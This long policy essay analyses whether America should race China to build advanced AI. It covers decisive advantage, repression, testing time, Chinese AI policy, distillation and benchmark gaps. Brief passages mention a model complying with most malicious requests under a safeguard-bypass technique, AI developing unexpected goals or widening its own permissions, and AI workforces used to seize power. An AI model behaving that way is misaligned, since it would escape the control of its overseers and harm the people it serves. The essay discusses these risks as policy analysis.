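A country has a decisive advantage only if it controls the AI that provides it. Very fast self-improvement could turn a lead of months into dominance, but it would also leave people less time to check that each new system does what they intend. So the leader would be most likely to lose control in the scenarios where a short lead would help most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of their points is conclusive. For example, companies might learn to protect their models, and more efficient algorithms might outweigh the diminishing returns.

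The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let one nuclear power conquer another. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome that protection, a country would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. Even perfect missile defence would not stop an enemy from smuggling in small bombs or releasing underwater drones near ports. Fearon also expects more ordinary delays, because even a brilliantly designed drone swarm must be built in factories, and an army must make thousands of decisions before it can use one.

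He does think a lead could matter in fights over limited territory. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but he thinks we can't discuss policy usefully if we may imagine any power that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

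That is a good reason not to rule out dominance, but the same uncertainty applies to whether any country would control such a system. The break-even sum can include dominance as a possibility. If there is a one-in-five chance that a rival's lead would be as bad as catastrophe, V_rival falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and the limit on added risk rises from 4.1 percentage points to about 5.5. That is still well below the 11.9 points that apply if the rival's lead is certain to be ruinous.

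### Values and rules

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes the case for leading in a continuing contest over AI and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. The company expects the countries that build the most advanced AI to shape the rules and norms for everyone. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could do much of that work instead. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and China exports such technology to other autocracies. Anthropic concludes that a Chinese lead could strengthen repression around the world.

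Aschenbrenner fears that such repression could become permanent. A dictator with an obedient robot army and police force would no longer have to worry about coups or uprisings, and near-perfect lie detection could expose any dissenter. He defends democracy because he says he doesn't know what the right values are, and so wants societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes. His argument doesn't depend on Americans having better values.

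Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the favourable one, America has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Better models attract allies, who expand the market for American AI and the coalition that sets its rules. In the other version, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them quickly at home and sells them cheaply abroad, especially in poorer countries.

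Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should lead in AI. In January 2025 he added that even parity with China would be dangerous, because China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses. That advantage, combined with China's industrial base, might give it a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes that passage in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, where he questions seven of the company's assumptions. He mainly disagrees about how quickly countries can put new AI to use. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability in weeks. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armed forces mainly through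 communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, a one-year lead is worth much less.

Ding also mocks the timetable, because Amodei's 2025 essay predicted transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and the new paper predicts it by 2028. This is one of his weaker points, since a delay of a year or two is weak evidence that the technology is far off. Some capabilities also reach users quickly. The makers of Firefox used Anthropic's Mythos model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Ding accepts that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, but he notes that a small OpenAI team that wrote no code by hand spent every Friday, for a time, cleaning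 up the AI's poor work. Armies will probably adapt more slowly than software companies.

Mythos is also Anthropic's best evidence that a few months can matter. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure before anyone fixed them. Ding sees some validity in this because China's rules on reporting software flaws might require companies to share what they find. But the rules are ambiguous, he says, and he isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Still, Firefox users in many countries benefited because a company that wanted to fix the bugs had the model first.

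Ding also rejects the idea that the choice is between a world of democratic AI and a world of authoritarian AI. The American company Perplexity lets subscribers use the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove its censorship. Ding compares the fear that Chinese AI will spread authoritarianism with the earlier hope that the internet would spread democracy. He thinks both exaggerate how far a technology determines a country's politics.

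A government that wants to monitor its citizens needs AI good enough for the job, which may be well short of the best in the world. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, China matches America's 2028 models by 2029 or 2030. An American lead might therefore delay automated repression in China by only a year or two, unless America used that time to change how China behaves. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are still slightly behind, but China gains influence through low prices and rapid adoption. Anthropic acknowledges that having the best models isn't enough. Much of the benefit it hopes for would therefore come from selling AI widely, which is a different goal from building it first.

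A long American lead could also endanger democracy in America. Rendall and colleagues argue, against Aschenbrenner, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, since an obedient machine army would protect an American ruler from revolt as well as it would a Chinese ruler. Fearon similarly argues that if AI did grant godlike powers, as some expect, no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with them. He cites research on how heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI companies might use an AI workforce loyal to one person to seize power.

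America has elections, courts and a free press, so this danger is probably smaller there than in a one-party state, but it still reduces the value of leading. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an American lead lets somebody seize power this way, and that the result is no better for the world than a Chinese lead. V_own then falls from 1 to 0.88, and the limit on added risk falls from 4.1 points to about 3.2. The case for leading still holds at these numbers, but it weakens as the lead approaches a monopoly.

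### Time for caution

A lead could also give a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks America may have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving itself, or divert much of its compute to alignment research. He says a country two years ahead could use part of its lead to do this, while one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety". Anthropic likewise warns that in a close contest companies will skip tests and governments will hesitate to regulate.

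Who arrives first may also matter, because developers differ in how careful they are. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

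Suppose, for illustration, that an American developer finishes a dangerous new system 12 months before its Chinese rival. Launching it immediately carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each month of testing removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Six months of testing cuts the risk to about 5.3 per cent, and the developer still launches six months ahead. A longer lead would allow more testing before the rival caught up.

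| Initial lead | Time spent testing | Lead at launch | Risk from the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | none | 12 months | 10% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5.3% |
| 3 months | none | 3 months | 10% |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 8.5% |
| 3 months | 3 months | none | 7.3% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months behind | 5.3% |

If a developer with a three-month lead completes the six-month test, its rival launches first, perhaps without testing anything. Spending half its lead on testing would give the developer less than a third of the reduction in risk.

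Even if the leader is 12 months ahead, the rival eventually launches its own system. If the rival launches without testing, it adds its own 10 per cent risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one launch ends in catastrophe is about 15 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if neither developer tests. If the leader shares what it has learned and the rival uses it, so that both launches carry a 5.3 per cent risk, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Roughly half the possible reduction in risk therefore depends on what the rival does.

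Aschenbrenner proposes that once America is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety norms and limits on proliferation, and America would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. He considers an earlier treaty fanciful because each side would be too tempted to break it. Rendall and colleagues think he assumes too much: that China wouldn't start a war to prevent American dominance, that it could then be made to accept the terms without intolerable losses, and that Washington would care about safety. Anthropic also expects talks with China to go best when America is far ahead. Ding replies that the tighter chip controls needed to gain that lead would undermine cooperation, especially if the two countries wanted to verify an agreement through the chips themselves.

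A leader also has to be willing to give up some of its lead to be cautious. It has one strong reason to do so, since a catastrophe would harm its own people too. But if it believes that a lead of a few months could bring lasting dominance, it also has a strong reason to keep every month. So the more persuasive Aschenbrenner's argument about decisive advantage is, the harder it is to expect the restraint he recommends.

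The lead over China also belongs to the country as a whole. An American company that pauses for six months may still be ahead of its Chinese rivals but lose its lead to another American company. A law requiring the same tests of every American developer would largely solve that problem, but many advocates of racing oppose such a law.

The record of American developers and officials is mixed so far. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in Perry World House's collection that by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He thinks the change is due partly to better testing methods and partly to competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they might relax their safeguards if others did. The White House shortened even its voluntary review scheme.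 But Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and Amodei has called for a slowdown.

How much a leader can slow down without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, an industry speaker agrees with Sacks's estimate that America leads by six to nine months, but says the lead might be about 18 months without Chinese distillation. A six-month pause would cut the current lead to three months at most. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that America can slow down and keep its lead, but should seek matching restraint from China.

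### People outside the leading country

If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, everyone else would depend on its restraint. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to lose its government or its status as a great power if America alone had superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference is meant to ease such fears, but nobody could hold America to it.

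Fearon's doubts about dominance are less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. A lead too small to overpower China might be more than enough to coerce Indonesia or Nigeria. People there have reason to care which country leads, but also to prefer that no country gets that far ahead.

A lead in setting rules would have more mixed effects. People abroad would benefit if American companies made AI that was harder to use for repression and American influence limited the spread of surveillance technology. However, in Anthropic's favourable scenario, Chinese companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. A poorer country would then have fewer suppliers and less bargaining power over prices or terms. In the unfavourable scenario, it could buy cheap Chinese AI, but this would give Beijing more influence over its infrastructure.

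Time spent on caution would help people everywhere, because a catastrophe wouldn't stop at the leader's borders. Someone in Jakarta gains as much from six months of careful testing in California as someone in San Francisco does. But she gains nothing from the lead if the leader never uses it for caution, and she has no vote on that decision.

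## Whether China is racing to build AGI

People who want America to race usually assume that China is trying to build AGI first and won't stop. In an AI race, developers or states move fast mainly because they want to get there before others. China could be progressing quickly without racing in that sense, since its companies also want customers and its government wants growth.

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggests that whether China takes AGI seriously depends on what one means by "AGI" and whom one means by "China". A planning official, a start-up founder and a robotics professor may all use the term "AGI" but want quite different things.

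### Signs of a race

If Chinese leaders believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate everyone else, we would expect them to name AGI as a priority and spend as much as they could on it. They would probably also gather scarce chips into one project, hide their best results, and treat safety rules as unacceptable delays.

None of these signs is conclusive. A state can easily announce a goal without pursuing it, low spending may only mean that a country can't buy what it wants, and a well-run secret programme would leave few traces. But if most of the signs are missing, anyone who claims that the Chinese state is racing needs other evidence.

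### What the government wants from AI

China's main blueprint for AI is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. Transformer points out that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It resembles the Internet+ initiative of 2015 and aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The target is to integrate AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

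The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, is more ambitious. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI, five times as many as in the previous plan, and computing power has its own chapter. The government also promises in the plan to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", according to the translation in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

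The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, and in 2017 that was a safe reading. Qian thinks it no longer is, because the same passage has a separate term for general-purpose models. Transformer emphasizes the word "explore", which suggests that Beijing hasn't committed to a particular route. I think both are right, in that the government does mean AGI but ranks it well below getting AI into factories and hospitals. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention the goal. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is worth betting everything on.

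Party writers want China to lead in AI. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in the Party theory magazine 红旗文稿, Yang Jianlei says China should move from following other countries' inventions to making its own. He calls for the "new whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates resources on key fields. But he describes AI as a tool of production and rejects what he sees as the Western habit of piling up compute and electricity. His ambition for China to win in AI is very different from the one American advocates of racing describe.

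### Money and chips

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, roughly estimates that America spends over $1 trillion a year on AI, at least 12 times China's $50 billion to $80 billion. He gave these figures in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast. There is also a gap between individual companies. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

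The state-owned Bank of China has also promised 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for the AI industry (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Low spending is weak evidence about intentions when export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, because a government might badly want AGI and still have no way to spend another $500 billion on it.

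How China uses the chips it already has is more informative. As of spring 2026, Transformer had found no concerted government effort to centralise compute, which a serious state AGI project would need. Graylin says about 10 or 12 Chinese developers have models near the frontier. One of them is a food delivery company, which trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips. If Beijing were rushing to build AGI, it would be very unlikely to leave that many scarce chips with a food delivery company.

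A secret AGI programme remains possible. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, notes that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of how much AI compute China has. Satellite pictures show data centres, but not which chips they contain or how heavily those chips are used. China has hidden strategic projects before, including its nuclear weapons programme and whole industrial cities in the remote west. Hiding the researchers would be harder, because China's top AI researchers are few and know each other.

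### Openness and secrecy

Chinese companies have released many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. According to Graylin, officials scolded DeepSeek for releasing such a good model, then changed their minds when the world responded well. In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of its powerful Kimi K3 model, apparently without close government scrutiny. If the Chinese government saw these models as steps towards a decisive weapon, it probably wouldn't let its rival download them.

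That openness may not last. Reuters reported the same month that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba have already closed some or all of theirs, at least partly to make money. Amadori and colleagues also cite reports that Chinese authorities had warned AI leaders against travelling to America.

Four ChinaTalk contributors predicted what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Three gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that the state would keep it in-house, and the fourth gave 45 per cent. Most thought a staged release was more likely, with ministries and trusted companies getting access first, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. Keeping the model in-house would show that Beijing values cyber weapons, but it could value them without believing in AGI.

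### Rules at home and proposals abroad

China has rules for AI itself, as well as for data and large platforms. Graylin says China regulates AI more than Europe does. Developers must have their models checked before release, and the Cyberspace Administration has checked more than 700. China also has rules on labelling AI-generated content, on addictive products and on virtual companions, and it makes developers liable for harm. Graylin thinks these rules haven't slowed Chinese companies much.

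However, these rules are only partly about the dangers that matter most here, and a government that censors AI strictly may still be careless about losing control of it. The checks cover political messaging as well as safety, and a ChinaTalk contributor saw little sign that the government tests whether new models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. VandeHei thinks the regime worries most about AI turning against the regime itself. In September 2026, China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned of "cognitive warfare" that could threaten ideological security.

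Official language about loss of control has become much stronger since the summer. In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. In November, writers for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, warned that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), an article on the journal's website about the difficulties of governing AI globally, repeated the warning. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called the November warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the November warning did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

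Chinese experts have begun to propose limits on AI. 光明网's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) reports that Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed four in a November lecture. AI could plan for itself, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it could not rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own upgrades, build a self-expanding supply of resources, or widen its own permissions. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (范, 2026), Fan Yaolin, who works at a research centre under the industry ministry, rejects building AGI first and adding guardrails later. Neither man makes policy, and Fang's limits would allow a great deal of self-improvement. Still, it would be surprising for state media to publish such arguments if the state had decided that speed came first.

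Abroad, China promotes its Global AI Governance Initiative, which its ambassador in Geneva presented at a UN meeting in July as a way to help countries share the benefits of AI. The *Qiushi* website also emphasizes inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of venture investment in AI. These proposals are easy to make and partly self-interested, since China would gain influence by supplying poorer countries with cheap AI. Beijing took an at least slightly more concrete step in September, when it agreed to a dialogue with Washington on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

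### What Chinese companies want

China's AI companies seem more intent on racing to AGI than its government does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2025 that his company was betting on three paths to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and sound. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has made AGI the company's primary objective and expects AI to improve itself until it surpasses human intelligence. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, a critical path to AGI, though he warns of risks to human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). Moonshot is investing heavily in coding agents, which American companies see as the first step towards automating AI research.

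Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from AI that learns by acting in the physical world, while American companies mostly count on self-improving software. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes a loop in which developers build a model that understands language and images, give it a robot body, and use the results of the robot's actions to improve the model. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) similarly found that China's top state-funded institutes were exploring forms of AGI that learn through a body.

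Robots learn more slowly than software, so this route would probably take longer. It also suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Qian suspects the chip shortage has helped make the theory popular, just as America's plentiful chips make the software route attractive there. If so, Chinese companies might change their theory when they get more chips.

Chinese developers are also doing much of the same work as American companies without using the same words. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, built a system that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, and a search for "AGI" in policy documents alone would miss both. However, MiniMax would want cheaper programming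 whatever it believed about AGI, so its use of AI to write code does not show that it is trying to build AGI.

Since the summer, Chinese developers have also been talking about self-improving AI. Thirty-five Chinese researchers published a five-level scheme for it (The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

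### Who is racing whom

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers behind *When the chips are down*, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between America and China for decisive advantage is largely an American story, and that the real contest to build AGI is mainly among American companies. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes that China is already competing for that advantage.

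We can test his view by imagining that China had no AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for customers, researchers and investors, and each would fear being overtaken. They would probably go a little slower, since they would have one less argument against regulation and fewer cheap competitors, but it is hard to believe that they would stop racing. If that is right, rules that bind all American developers equally would help even without China's agreement.

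Critics of this view can say it is becoming outdated. Amadori and colleagues already counted Alibaba, alongside Meta, among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. VandeHei says Chinese companies stay within months of the American leaders with a fraction of the investment. Qian agrees that Beijing hasn't committed to AGI, but warns that the comforting picture of a China interested only in applications is getting harder to sustain.

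Fast-improving models show that Chinese companies are capable, but they don't show that the state is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think an AGI race was under way in 2025. In October 2026, they and Matthew Rendall wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The evidence on chips and open models supports their view. I would be fairly surprised if Beijing were already running a crash programme, but much less surprised if it started one within a few years.

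Whether China is racing may not matter much to the competition argument, though. Its premise is that China will build advanced AI anyway, and companies chasing profits could do that without a national plan. Chinese developers would probably keep going if America slowed down, at least for a while. The record doesn't support the stronger claim that Beijing will pursue AGI at full speed whatever Washington does.

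### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the rhetoric of a race carried its own risks. Suppose American leaders declare that they are racing for global dominance. Chinese leaders, who had mostly wanted AI for their factories, then have to consider what happens if the Americans succeed, so they start a crash programme as insurance. American officials discover the programme, conclude that they were right to race and speed up further.

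A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a change in belief could be enough. Let p be the chance, in the eyes of Chinese leaders, that America will gain lasting dominance through AGI unless they respond. Dominance would cost China 100 units, a crash programme would halve the chance of it, and the programme itself would cost 10 units. The programme is worth its cost when

p × 50 > 10

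or when p is above 20 per cent. If American speeches and policies raise p from 10 to 30 per cent, China's best choice changes, even though nothing about the technology has changed.

This can happen in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each side would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side races regardless. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating and who each chase a hare if they doubt the others. China has so far not pooled its chips despite enormous American spending, and that fits the stag hunt better. But China may also be holding back because it doesn't believe in AGI yet, in which case it might race once it does, whatever America says.

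Direct evidence that American talk has changed Chinese behaviour is limited. The Chinese participant who said that America's AI Action Plan had made life hard for advocates of guardrails was describing a real effect on debate, rather than on spending. American ideas about AGI do reach Chinese readers. In August 2026 a columnist on the website Sina Finance presented Aschenbrenner's forecasts of an intelligence explosion and a national contest over compute (余, 2026, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*). The same column also covered the risk of human extinction, so the case for speed isn't the only American idea reaching China.

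The timing also suggests that America isn't to blame for all of China's growing interest in AGI. Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan. Qian traces some of the Five-Year Plan's wording to ideas that Chinese scientists were promoting in 2024 and 2025. These scientists had their own reasons to want AGI research and learned to present it as serving the government's economic goals.

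Chinese reactions to the American debate about slowing down were more hostile. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace and tighter chip controls, and said that any slowdown should preserve America's lead. China's foreign ministry condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Two days later the state-run *Global Times* quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who thought American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. "No company will actually slow down," he said (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu argued that expensive safety reviews would protect the largest American companies from competitors (虎嗅网, 2026, *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词*).

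The *Global Times* chooses experts who support the government's position, so these quotations are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But Ma's suspicion isn't unreasonable, because Amodei had asked China to accept fewer chips and a permanent second place, and had offered only a somewhat safer world in return.

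## Whether moving faster widens the lead

A country that speeds up its AI developers reaches each new capability sooner. Its lead grows only if its rival doesn't also get there sooner, and the rival might, because AI companies learn a great deal from their competitors.

### Where a lead comes from

Scott Alexander divides the AI race into compute, models and applications in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Companies use compute to train models, then use the models in offices, factories or weapons.

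Compute is the easiest part of the lead to measure. Alexander estimates that America has about ten times as much as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. Anthropic cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. These percentages compare two companies rather than the two countries. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, which adds to America's advantage, but Chinese developers use many American chips, which reduces it.

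Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same compute, but finding them takes experiments that also need compute. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in chips to grow into an advantage in algorithms. America also leads in private investment in AI, which The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion, 23 times China's. The two countries are closer in talent. Anthropic calls the researchers at Chinese companies world-class, and Stanford found that the number of AI specialists moving to America has fallen steeply.

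### How far behind Chinese models are

Despite these advantages, most measurements put America's lead at months rather than years. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre for AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier.

The testers used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cyber security, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, they treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

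p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI's testers then fitted θ and δ to the results of all the models. DeepSeek V4 performed close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the gap was only about two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because its testers committed to their benchmarks in advance and included two whose tasks are not public.

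Several widely quoted figures make the gap look tiny. In Business Today (2026), Stanford's researchers say the gap "has effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent for June, and the state-run newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3 per cent in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But a gap in percentage points depends heavily on the tests used. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 on a mathematics test that was easy for both. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

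The same thing happened with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had given the model 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and it failed to use any of them to run code of its choice. The strongest American models succeeded with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

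Even so, the gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one index, calculated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It puts the average for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. The gap may now be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

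A range of four to nine months is therefore reasonable for late 2026. It applies only to released models, and companies in both countries may have better ones they haven't released.

### How followers catch up

If ten times the compute is worth one to two years, China is closer behind than its chips alone would allow. This is partly because finding out how to do something takes much longer than repeating it. Developers publish many of their methods, and a competitor that knows which ones worked can skip the failed experiments. Alexander thinks most advances in either country quickly reach the other, by diffusion or by theft. A competitor can also get a whole model at once, by stealing it or by downloading it if the developer releases the weights.

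The clearest evidence is of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it as often as it likes.

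Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, though, and it still takes a good deal of compute. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied on it too much would end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers gave as much weight to engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results lend support to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model.

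How much a leader gains by moving faster depends heavily on how much its rival copies. Suppose that an important capability is 36 months away for the leader and 44 months away for its rival, so the lead is eight months. If the leader works 20 per cent faster, it arrives after 30 months. The table gives the result for different kinds of rival.

| Situation | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Lead |
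|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 36 months | 44 months | 8 months |
| Leader 20% faster, rival works alone at its old pace | 30 months | 44 months | 14 months |
| Leader 20% faster, rival copies after 8 months | 30 months | 38 months | 8 months |
| Both work 20% faster | 30 months | 36.7 months | 6.7 months |
| Leader keeps its pace, copying takes 12 months | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months |

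If a rival copies everything the leader builds eight months later, extra effort that gives the leader a capability six months sooner also gives it to the rival six months sooner, and the lead is still eight months. The leader's best model is further ahead of the rival's at any given moment, which might matter in a war, but the leader has no more time for safety testing than before.

A supporter of racing can reply that the leader still has to keep moving. If it stopped, Chinese developers could catch up in eight months by copying alone, and would probably then overtake it because they can also invent things. This is a good argument against stopping, but a weaker one for going 20 per cent faster, unless the rival is speeding up anyway.

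Real rivals both copy and invent. American companies have far outspent Chinese ones, yet Epoch estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, roughly as one would expect if copying were important. But the lag has varied from four months to 14, so copying doesn't take a fixed time. American companies can slow copying by guarding their models. They can also choose not to release their best models, although they then earn less from them.

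### What safety rules cost in time

People who oppose safety rules because of China need to estimate how far those rules would set American developers back. Alexander gives the most explicit estimate. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. All three have a similar focus, requiring the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they can.

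Two non-profit groups that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion it would cost to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested an overall figure of 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. America's compute would then fall from 10 times China's to about 9.8 times.

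His figures can be turned into time. If ten times the compute is worth T months, and each equal proportional increase is worth the same amount of time, the loss is

T × log₁₀(10 ÷ 9.8)

With T between 12 and 24 months, the rules delay America by three to six days. If Alexander's estimate is ten times too low and the rules add 20 per cent to the cost of training, the delay is one to two months. That would be a substantial part of an eight-month lead, so the argument depends on his estimate being right to within about a factor of ten.

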